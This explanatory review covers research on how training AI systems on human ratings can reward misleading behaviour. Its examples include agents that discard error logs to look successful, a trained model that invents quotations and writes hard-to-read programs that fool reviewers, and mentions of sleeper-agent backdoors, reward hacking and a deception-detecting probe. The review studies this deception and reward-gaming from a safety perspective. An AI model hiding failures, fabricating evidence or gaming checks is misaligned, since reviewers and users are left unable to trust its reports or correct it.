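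| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but discarding them looks 1 point better to the reviewer, so RLHF selects discarding. This is an example of deceptive inflation. The reviewer's average overestimation, Ē⁺, rises from 0 to 1.5, which is the sum of the apparent gain of 1 point and the true loss of 0.5.

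The reviewer is already wary, assuming a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure, but training favors hiding errors until she puts that chance above 5/6, or about 83%. Once the agent discards its errors every time, a silent log always means a hidden failure, so she should be certain of one. If she were, she would value the policy at its true 3 points, and training would favor logging errors again. Silent logs would then stop appearing, and she would get no new evidence about what they mean. Her ratings therefore change the policy that determines what she should believe.

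More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose the chance of success falls to 10%, so that the best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, which has a true value of 1. Suppose also that the reviewer is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure. She now values a silent log at −4.4, which is lower than a visible failure, so the agent no longer gains by hiding errors. But stopping also leaves a silent log, so she rates the agent higher if it attempts an installation that will probably fail and logs any failure. Both the true value of that attempt and her estimate of it are −2.5. The agent gives up 3.5 points of real value to avoid looking as if it hid a failure, which is called overjustification.

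When the chance that CUDA installs successfully is above zero but below a third, RLHF does not lead to the best policy, however suspicious the reviewer is of a silent log. An agent that tries the installation and discards errors leaves the same silent log as one that stops, unless the installation succeeds, in which case the log looks excellent. Trying therefore looks better on average than stopping.

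Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training agents on the choices of a simulated reviewer. The agents switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the point the theory predicted. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show how people read logs, because the environment had only seven states and the reviewer was designed to follow the model.

### Allowing for what the reviewer saw

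Ordinary RLHF treats a reviewer's rating as a judgement of what happened. If developers knew what the reviewer believed, they could treat the rating as a judgement of what she thought had happened and infer her values from it. Lang and colleagues' second example shows how this can work.

Here the agent installs the programming language Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The NumPy installation again succeeds half the time. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1. By default the log shows only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as a skipped one. The agent can instead produce a long, detailed log that proves success, but this annoys the reviewer, which takes away 1 point. Compared with skipping NumPy, an attempt with the default log is truly worth 2 points on average, and one with the detailed log is worth 1.5.

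If the reviewer is 90% confident that a silent log means success, she values it at 4.5, and RLHF trains the agent to skip the installation and still get credit for it. If she is only 10% confident, she values the silent log at 0.5, and RLHF trains the agent to produce the long log she doesn't want.

A learner that is given the 90% figure can correct for it. Comparisons between runs with unambiguous logs already determine the value of skipping NumPy, which we can call zero. If a quiet installation is worth v, then 0.9v + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, so v is 5. The learner now gives 5 points to real installations and none to skipped ones, so the agent installs NumPy quietly.

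Across the two examples, the researchers tried four settings in which ordinary RLHF went wrong. Accounting for the reviewer's beliefs led to the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The lucky success and the one failure both came from the CUDA example, where the feedback does not contain enough information.

### Different values, same feedback

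When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether the agent had arranged to log errors or discard them. If the reviewer thinks both equally likely, the learner can infer from her ratings of that log only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 10. She might value each at 10 points, or value a success with errors logged at 0 and one with errors discarded at 20. If the learner settles on the second possibility and leaves every other value unchanged, it will estimate that discarding errors is worth 8 points on average and logging them −1.5. The agent will then hide its errors, even though the learner has modelled the reviewer's beliefs perfectly.

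Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom the ambiguity. Theorem 5.2 describes it exactly. Let **B** be the table of the reviewer's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each history. A set of values G̃ for the histories fits all her choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is a change that averages to zero under every row of **B**. The change must also come from assigning points to the separate states that the system passes through, and this requirement sometimes rules out everything but zero. It does so in the NumPy example, where the learner can work out the value of skipping from other runs. More comparisons can't reduce the ambiguity, since the theorem already assumes an unlimited number. The researchers even give a case in which some values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF would.

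### How exact must the model of her beliefs be?

No developer will know a reviewer's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 offers some reassurance for cases with no ambiguity. If the assumed table of beliefs differs from the true one by at most a small amount ρ, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where the bars measure the size of an error or a set of values, and Q depends on the true table of beliefs. Small mistakes about her beliefs therefore cause only small mistakes about her values. But Q can be very large if her beliefs barely distinguish some of the values in question.

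In the NumPy example, misjudging the reviewer's confidence by ten percentage points can be harmless or can change what the agent does. If she is 90% confident that a silent log means success, the log is worth 4.5 points to her. Developers who assume 80% infer that NumPy is worth 4.5/0.8, or about 5.6 points instead of 5, and the agent still does the right thing. If she is 10% confident and they assume 20%, the silent log is worth 0.5 points to her, so they infer a value of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 points. A quiet installation then seems to be worth 0.75 points on average, less than the 1.5 for a detailed one, so the agent goes back to producing long logs.

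### Do people form beliefs like this?

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that several of their model's assumptions are false. People don't calculate expected values, and their errors aren't purely random. The researchers consider the assumption of near-rational choice optimistic and expect real reviewers to cause problems at least as bad. That seems right about the danger, since raters' biases about tone and length add to the problems caused by what they can't see. But false assumptions could undermine the remedy, because a learner that corrects for a belief the reviewer doesn't hold, or for a rule of choice she doesn't follow, may draw worse conclusions than one that takes her ratings at face value.

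Lang and colleagues construct a case where reviewers can't avoid the problem by rating differently, which the online shop can illustrate. The assistant can leave the double charges alone, apply a quick patch, or make a full repair that also handles resent payments. The patch always produces a report that all tests pass. The repair produces the same report 95% of the time, but otherwise it fails visibly and leaves the shop as it was. The reviewer can't tell the passing reports apart, so she has to rate them the same. If she prefers passing reports to visible failures, training favours the patch because it earns her approval more often than the repair. If she prefers visible failures, training favours doing nothing. The repair is best for the shop, but no consistent preference between the two results will lead training to it.

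The model also assumes that the reviewer's observations depend on the state of the computer and not directly on what the system does or writes. This excludes, for example, an assistant that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. In the CUDA example, the installation software writes the log, and the agent can suppress the log but can't forge it. A system that writes its own report has more ways to mislead, so the examples probably understate the problem for chatbots.

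The least realistic assumption may be that a reviewer assigns a probability to every possible history, since even a short session at a computer has far too many. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace histories with features, the general properties that a person cares about. In the robot hand example, "the hand is holding the ball" is a feature. Each feature has a true strength in a given history, and the reviewer forms a belief about that strength from what she observes. Her rating is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by how much she values the feature. If the developers know that she thought the robot was holding the ball, they can attribute her approval to that feature and from then on reward the robot for actually holding the ball.

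This version also covers a reviewer who sees everything but can't judge it, such as someone who reads every line of a mathematical proof and is still wrong about the feature "correct". The 2024 model can only treat such a person as having seen too little.

Ambiguity remains, and features make its source easier to see. Suppose the shop manager cares about two features of a payment fix, that it handles double clicks and that it handles resent payments. Whenever a report says that all tests pass, the manager believes that both features are present and gives it 7 out of 10. These ratings don't show how the 7 points divide between the features. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the values if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the reviewer has at some point believed to be present. The example doesn't meet this condition, because a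 fix that handles only double clicks can occur, but the manager has never believed that a fix did only that.

The developers could get the missing information by describing such a fix to the manager and asking for a rating. If the manager gives it 2, then handling resent payments must be worth the other 5 points, and the faulty fix that earned 7 deserves 2. Lang and Forré allow for such observations, which can come from outside the system's actual work, including from simulations designed to probe a person's opinions.

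Listing everything a person cares about is impossible, so they also relax the requirement for an exact model. They instead look for a model whose features a linear formula can translate into the reviewer's, in a way that agrees with her beliefs about each observation. This larger model can replace the true one if the feedback leaves no ambiguity within it. They suggest building it from a foundation model, a large AI system trained on broad data, because researchers have used linear methods to extract from language models' internal representations many concepts that people recognise.

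The proposal is preliminary, and Lang and Forré's work is theoretical. A suitable model would have to represent both that the payment fix fails when a phone resends a payment and that the manager, having read the report, believes the fix works. Without the manager's belief, the model would treat the 7 as praise for a faulty fix, as ordinary RLHF does. If it represented only that belief, it would capture what the manager wanted but miss that the assistant had failed to deliver it.

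## Do people understand more from the explanations they like?

The results about reviewers who see only a silent log depend on assumptions about how people form beliefs. To find out whether real readers learn more from the explanations they prefer, researchers have to measure both how much people like an explanation and what they can do after reading it. A review cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) found that a large portion of the research on explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, relied on user satisfaction questionnaires, which measure only liking.

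### Explanations that explain nothing

If liking followed understanding, people would dislike explanations they learned nothing from. Psychologists call such explanations placebic, after the placebo, because they have the form of an explanation but add no information. Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they found that people would accept a small inconvenience even if the reason given for it was uninformative.

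Shymanski and colleagues compared empty and useful explanations in an experiment with 189 people in the United States. Participants chose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the American public pension. The best age depends on lifespan, marital status and the size of the basic benefit. Hardly any participants called themselves experts. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right age after each one. A third got no further help. Another third also read an empty explanation from an AI assistant, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest read a useful one, for example that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then took a test on ten new cases, without explanations, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

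In the test, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 years after none. The gap between useful and empty explanations is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .0025). Here p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. The advantage of useful explanations over none is less certain, because it was significant for the bonus money people earned (p = .036) but not for the size of their errors (p = .073).

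The two groups that had an assistant were about equally satisfied with it. The researchers could rule out a difference of half a point or more on a 7-point scale (p = .048). But two of the three statements used to measure satisfaction were about enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent". Participants also rated how well the practice had prepared them and whether the explanations had helped. Those who received useful explanations gave slightly higher ratings on both, by 0.23 and 0.30 standard deviations, but the results could not establish either a difference between the groups or equality. So people enjoyed an assistant that taught them nothing about as much as one that taught them something, though a larger experiment might find that they can tell which one helped.

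People who did better in the test also gave higher ratings to the practice and to the explanations (the correlations between rating and error were −0.39 and −0.32). However, everyone had seen their errors and bonuses before they filled in the questionnaire, so they could judge the explanations by their results. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually don't have that information.

### Why jargon satisfies

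Technical vocabulary can make an empty explanation more attractive. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo report nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of the explanations were circular, meaning they only restated what they were supposed to explain. One said that candy can produce light when crushed because it is crushed. The version with jargon added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Others described part or all of the real mechanism. The researchers either added jargon to the plain text or replaced plain words with it, keeping the length about the same. The table gives the resulting changes in ratings on a 7-point scale.

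| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon as replacement | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The three changes of 0.10 or less could be chance. Jargon therefore made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular, and never made them easier to understand. People still preferred better explanations overall. Plain circular explanations scored about 2.8 for satisfaction and plain complete ones about 4.4, though different people rated each kind. Adding jargon to a circular explanation closed about two-fifths of that gap.

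Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation written in plain language, but assume that unfamiliar terms fill it. When asked directly, people judged circular explanations to have fewer gaps if they contained jargon. The effect persisted when the researchers invented the terms, for example by changing "hydrolysis" to "dryholysis", so the terms could not have taught readers any chemistry.

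The illusion weakened when people had to use what they had read. In one experiment, 512 people rated how satisfying they found circular explanations, wrote their own explanations of the same phenomena, and then rated the originals again. Satisfaction fell by 0.42 points for the versions with jargon and rose by 0.13 for the plain ones, roughly halving the advantage of jargon. Asking a follow-up question that a circular explanation couldn't answer had a similar effect.

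Reading jargon also made people more confident in their own ability to explain. Before writing an explanation, they predicted how good another person would find it. Most of those who had read jargon then wrote explanations without any. They had expected ratings about 0.8 points higher than people who had read the plain version, but 421 new readers saw no clear difference in quality. Their predictions barely correlated with the ratings they received (0.06), although the correlation rose to 0.16 when they predicted again after writing.

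These experiments did not test people's knowledge of the science, and readers judged comprehensibility for themselves. The results still matter for how developers word questions to raters. Asking "How satisfying was this?" would reward empty jargon. Asking about comprehensibility would avoid that, but it would penalise complete and accurate explanations for using technical terms. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that language models may pick up jargon because people respond to it, though they did not study any model's output.

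### Preferred explanations and missed errors

People may like an explanation that makes them worse at noticing bad advice. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to look at photographs of meals and decide whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI system recommended an answer for each of 24 meals and was wrong about a quarter of the time. Some of its explanations showed four plates that the system classed as similar and left participants to draw the conclusion. Others listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Each of the 65 participants used both kinds.

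Most participants preferred the ingredient lists to the similar plates (63%), trusted them more (65%) and found them more helpful (68%). But when the system's recommendation was wrong, people followed it 52% of the time with ingredient lists and 37% of the time with similar plates. When the recommendation was right, they did about equally well with either kind of explanation.

These participants compared the two kinds of explanation directly, much as raters do in RLHF. A developer who followed their preferences would have chosen the kind with which people missed more of the system's errors. The developer might not have noticed, because the system was usually right and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient lists took more mental effort, so people relied on the recommendation instead.

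Adding explanations to the recommendations did help. People answered 46% of the questions correctly on their own, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with recommendations and explanations. They also rated the system as more helpful when it gave explanations. So their ratings were a good guide to whether the system should explain its recommendations, but not to which explanation it should give. Even with explanations, people did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have given them a score of about 75%.

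Preferences also changed with the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the system would decide. Most of them (62%) preferred the similar plates. Participants predicted correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, so measuring only prediction would have missed the 15-point difference in false positive rates between the two.

People can also trust a system more when its explanations are worse, because a truthful explanation may reveal a flaw in the system. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

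### Explaining answers that readers cannot check

Someone who asks a chatbot a hard physics question may have only the chatbot's explanation by which to judge the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied readers in that position in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people overestimate the accuracy of language models when they see the models' default explanations.

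Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

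The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's chain of thought, the reasoning text it had written before answering. A third saw a summary of that text, which is roughly what several AI companies show their users. The other two groups read explanations that a different model had written afterwards. One group's explanations argued that the answer was right, and the other's gave arguments on both sides.

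| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All judgements correct | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

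Readers rated how much each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave one-sided arguments the highest ratings, although these should have rated poorly by that standard, since the model that wrote them had no part in producing the answer. Readers given these arguments also accepted more wrong answers than any other group. The chain of thought got the lowest ratings but tied for the best accuracy. Overall, the ratings gave little indication of how useful an explanation was, though they didn't simply reverse the order of usefulness, since two-sided explanations did fairly well on both ratings and accuracy.

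Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade readers without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. Readers who saw the chain of thought accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers as readers who saw no explanation, but about 15 percentage points more of the right ones. The chain of thought therefore helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones as much as two-sided explanations did. Among readers who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with no explanation, 58.9% with the chain of thought and 56.7% with two-sided explanations.

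The samples are also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point fall in false positives with two-sided explanations is about one standard error, and chance often produces a difference that large. Two-sided explanations are promising, but this experiment can't establish that they help people catch errors.

The ratings of individual explanations show more clearly how liking relates to belief. People who read the chain of thought accepted 87% of the answers whose reasoning they found helpful, and 36% of the others. The published percentages imply that 55% of the answers in the "helpful" group were right, compared with 44% of the rest. Answers with "helpful" reasoning were therefore 11 percentage points more likely to be right, but 51 points more likely to be accepted. It is unclear whether finding the reasoning helpful led people to accept the answer. They judged the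 answer before they rated the explanation, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer. Either way, a developer who rewarded chains of thought for seeming helpful would mostly be rewarding those that came with accepted answers.

### When the readers are language models

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used language models as readers, which let them collect 2,730 judgements on five tasks. They tested explanations of a statistical model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned its forecasts and the importance of each input into short narratives. In an earlier study, automated grading had given such narratives high marks for plausibility and clarity. The same two language models then served as readers who always had the forecast and the data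 behind it, and the researchers varied whether they also saw a narrative.

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how far off a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Repeat of that task, with a placebo group | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes with its inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge a new forecast after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
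| Notice that a forecast rests on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. The narratives may still have helped, since accuracy rose slightly in three of the four tasks and the estimates were imprecise. In the fourth task, the narratives could have done anything from lowering the odds of a correct answer by a quarter to more than quadrupling them.

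The evidence that narratives inflated readers' confidence through the mere presence of text is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the first task, average confidence on a 5-point scale was 3.33 with neither the narrative nor the figures on input importance and past accuracy, 3.81 with the figures alone, and 3.92 with both. The increase from adding the narrative could easily be chance (p = .62), and the figures had a much larger effect.

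The placebo test, in which some readers received a narrative about a different week, gives the claim some support. Confidence was 3.81 with no narrative, 3.90 with the wrong one and 3.95 with the right one. The increase was significant for the right narrative (p = .002) and narrowly missed significance for the wrong one (p = .051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two narratives, but that doesn't show that their content made no difference.

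The last task produced the clearest result. The researchers corrupted the consumption figures for earlier weeks so that winter use looked low and summer use looked high. This made the forecasts unreliable, but the narratives explained them as if nothing were wrong. Readers flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative and 15% with one. On uncorrupted data, readers with narratives were right slightly more often. Average accuracy over normal weeks would therefore have hidden the harm, as overall accuracy did in the experiment with meals.

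Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not respond as people do, and they call for human studies. Their quality marks also came from automated grading. The experiments therefore show that a highly rated type of narrative can hide a fault from another model, but not how people would rate or use such a narrative.

### Predicting what the system will do next

Reading an explanation might also help people predict a system's other answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed a way to test this, called counterfactual simulatability. A "counterfactual" here is a related question the user could have asked but didn't.

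In one example, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and its facts are correct. A reader would expect GPT-4 also to say that pork belly is hard to find there, but when the researchers asked, it said pork belly was not hard to find.

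The full test has four steps.

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions, ten for each explanation of this kind.
3. People read the explanation and decide what answer, if any, it implies for each related question. The researchers drop the questions for which it implies none.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with what people expected.

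Let C\* be the set of remaining questions. For each question x′ in it, h(x′) is the answer people expect and o(x′) is the answer the model gives. The precision of the explanation is the share that match:

precision = (1 / |C\*|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

Here |C\*| is the number of questions in the set, and 1[…] equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An explanation could achieve perfect precision by applying only to near-copies of the original question, so the researchers also measure its generality:

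generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″)

where α(x′, x″) is the similarity of two different questions in C\*, and the average covers all such pairs.

For example, suppose the Casablanca explanation comes with four related questions, about pork belly, ham, pepperoni pizza and taxis. The explanation implies nothing about taxis, so that question isn't counted. If GPT-4 gives the expected answer about ham and pizza but not about pork belly, precision is 2/3, or 67%. If the similarities between the three pairs of remaining questions are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, their average is 0.6 and generality is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4.

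In the real experiment, precision on yes-or-no questions was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the answer made no clear difference. As a check, Chen and colleagues had models write explanations for the answer they had not chosen. Precision dropped from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect a very misleading explanation.

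### Does a plausible explanation predict better?

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, judging by its facts and logic. They then compared plausibility with precision, meaning how well the explanation predicted the model, across four explanations of the same question, two from each model. They found no visible connection between the two, with a correlation of 0.012, or 0.021 when they used ranks. The raters agreed to some extent about what sounded plausible, as their ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38.

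Noise may have hidden a modest relationship between plausibility and precision. Only a little over half of the related questions were usable, which left about six per explanation. With so few, chance alone would typically move an explanation's precision by about 16 percentage points, while the average difference between the two models was only 5.5 points. A strong relationship would still be hard to miss across many questions.

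The researchers infer that RLHF may not make explanations more precise, but they did not train any model on the ratings. If the correlation really is 0.012, keeping the most plausible of 16 explanations would raise precision by 1.77 × 0.012, or about 0.02 standard deviations, according to the formula for best-of-n sampling. So rewarding plausibility would barely change precision. It would lower precision if the correlation were negative, but nothing in this experiment suggests that it is. To find out whether ratings make a model more misleading, researchers would need to train one on them.

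The readers' expectations also differ from a real user's, because the researchers told readers to stick to what the explanation implied and to use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. An experienced user might have guessed that GPT-4 would be inconsistent about pork. Precision therefore measures how reliable an explanation is for someone who accepts what it implies.

### Longer answers and the missing comparison

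Yes-or-no questions make it easy to decide whether a prediction was right. With a summary or a piece of advice, no reader could predict the exact wording. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, solved this by splitting each explanation into small pieces of information. For a news summary, one piece might be that the summary should include the key event. A new article counts only if it contains everything that the explanation mentions, and precision becomes

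precision = (pieces that appear in the new output) / (all pieces in the explanation)

For medical advice, the symptoms in the explanation determine which new questions count, and only the recommendations enter the precision score.

In the part of the study with human annotators, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 81% to 89% for news summaries but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. The same contrast appeared in a larger automated test of three models. The explanations of summaries were also more general, since advice such as "include the key event" applies to almost any article. Medical advice can change completely when a patient mentions one more detail.

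Part of the gap may come from the method. GPT-4 Turbo also did the splitting, and annotators judged the splitting correct for 96% of the news explanations but only 57% of the medical ones. The researchers attribute the low medical scores to the model's behaviour, because precision reached 100% when they gave the model its own explanation to follow.

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that explanations help users predict summaries. Precision alone can't show this, because most people would expect a news summary to include the key event without reading any explanation. Readers learn a good deal from an explanation with 80% precision if they could have predicted only 40% of the summary's contents without it, but nothing if they could already predict 80%. The same problem applies to the 81% to 84% for GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, since readers might guess many of those by knowing the right answer.

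A fair test therefore needs a group that makes the same predictions without seeing the explanation. The electricity experiments included such a group for the task of predicting how a forecast changes with its inputs, but the small advantage from reading the narrative could be due to chance (p = .27). The readers were also language models, and the narratives described a separate forecasting program, so the result doesn't show whether people predict a chatbot's behavior better after reading its explanation of itself.

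## Has training on ratings made models better at misleading reviewers?

None of the experiments on readers trained a model on the ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained two small language models and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. After training, the outputs got more approval but were barely better, and people accepted many more of the wrong answers. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A re-examination published in 2026 on the conference's blog track found that, in one of the two tasks, the model was given only the opening of the text it had to answer questions about, and the reward model was given none of it.

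### Misleading by accident and by design

Wen and colleagues wanted to observe a model misleading people when nobody had intended it to, which they call "U-Sophistry" (U for unintended). Most earlier studies had produced "I-Sophistry", which researchers cause intentionally in order to study it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), for example, trained a "sleeper agent", a model that writes subtly faulty code whenever a certain trigger appears in the request. Denison and colleagues (2024) designed rewards to be easy to exploit. Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained a model in the ordinary way, but in the part of their study with human judges, they told it to deceive people. A sceptic could say that the models in all three studies misled because somebody taught or told them to.

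Many accidents with rewards are easy for people to spot, like the overlong answers described earlier. A model steering a boat in a racing game learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly because hits earned points. Another model wrote barely readable summaries that did well on an automatic score.

To demonstrate unintended sophistry, an experiment must therefore train a model in the ordinary way and show that the result misleads real people. Wen and colleagues distinguish correctness, reviewers' verdicts and the training score, which correspond to w, h and r above. They expected a model trained to raise r to exploit flaws that reviewers share, raising h while w stayed the same. Misleading reviewers this way is harder than fooling a reward model, because the model never receives the judgements of the people who will later review it.

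### Two tasks and three training scores

The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 English words. For each question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had settled the right answers beforehand. In the programming task, from a collection called APPS, the model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests that came with the puzzle, 34 on average.

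Both models were small for language models, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) each. Llama 2 7B first learned the reading task by imitating example answers and arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B learned programming from correct solutions. The researchers then trained both models further with reinforcement learning.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. The "task-specific" one learned from 8,525 verdicts that people gave, without a time limit, on answers and arguments in an earlier study. The "general" one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users ask two models the same question and choose the better response.

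No large collection of human verdicts on the programs existed, so Wen and colleagues used a training score that approximated them. In a pilot study, reviewers usually judged a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The score was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests supplied with the puzzle, and 0 otherwise. It correlated with reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one reviewer and another (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and the verdicts (0.49).

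In the final test, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage, although most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read it. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the program on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dropped those who did badly or carelessly in practice rounds. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was right at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

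### More approval without more right answers

Training increased approval in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. The table gives the results for 250 questions per task.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
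| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. This keeps the comparison fair, because the trained model's mistakes might otherwise have been on questions that were harder to judge.

After training with the task-specific reward, reviewers who read the model's arguments were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. Training raised the share of wrong answers they approved by 24 points but their overall approval rate by only 6, which suggests that they also approved a smaller share of the correct answers.

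Wen and colleagues checked whether a few easily fooled reviewers could explain the result. In each case, between 71% and 90% of reviewers made more mistakes on the trained model's answers. The increase was unlikely to be chance for the reading task (p = .003 with either reward) and only just reached significance for programming (p = .049), which had ten reviewers. Reviewers also hadn't stopped trying. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

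Reviewers also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, more of them said they were 100% sure of wrong answers. In the programming task, they mostly moved to 75%, perhaps because they knew the puzzles were hard and didn't want to vouch for any program completely. The researchers advise caution with these figures because they designed the bonuses to discourage people from answering 50%.

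### What the misleading outputs looked like

In the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was often irrelevant or made no sense. The trained model invented quotations and statistics that fitted its answer. One reviewer agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing and gave the statistics as the reason. At other times the model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, which is harder to catch because a reviewer who looks up the quotation will find it. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, while the trained model kept to one side and its faulty reasoning was less obvious.

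The programs changed in a similar way. Many of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of a reviewer's three to five tests, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also tended to be harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled conditions, so reviewers gave up following the logic and relied on their tests. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair of faulty programs, the reviewer caught the untrained model's version, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but approved the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%.

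Training rewarded programs that pass simple tests, so it is not very surprising that these programs mislead reviewers who write simple tests. But the reviewers' tests were different from the ones used in training, so what the model learned also worked on human reviewers.

### Training on true correctness

Reinforcement learning might make a model's output more persuasive regardless of what is rewarded. To test this, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward, which the model earned only if its answer was right or its program passed every test. People judged the model's responses to 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before.

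In the reading task, this model's arguments were generally unconvincing because nothing rewarded it for arguing well, and many reviewers said they were unsure. When judging programs, reviewers became more confident and better calibrated. The comparison suggests that flaws in the training score, rather than reinforcement learning by itself, caused most of the misleading.

### A detector that stopped working

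A developer who can't rely on reviewers might hope to detect deception inside the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) did this for the sleeper agent with a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity. They recorded the activity as the model read "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether it was a helpful AI, took the difference, and measured how closely the activity during other tasks matched the direction of that difference. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random bad output above a random good one, was 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

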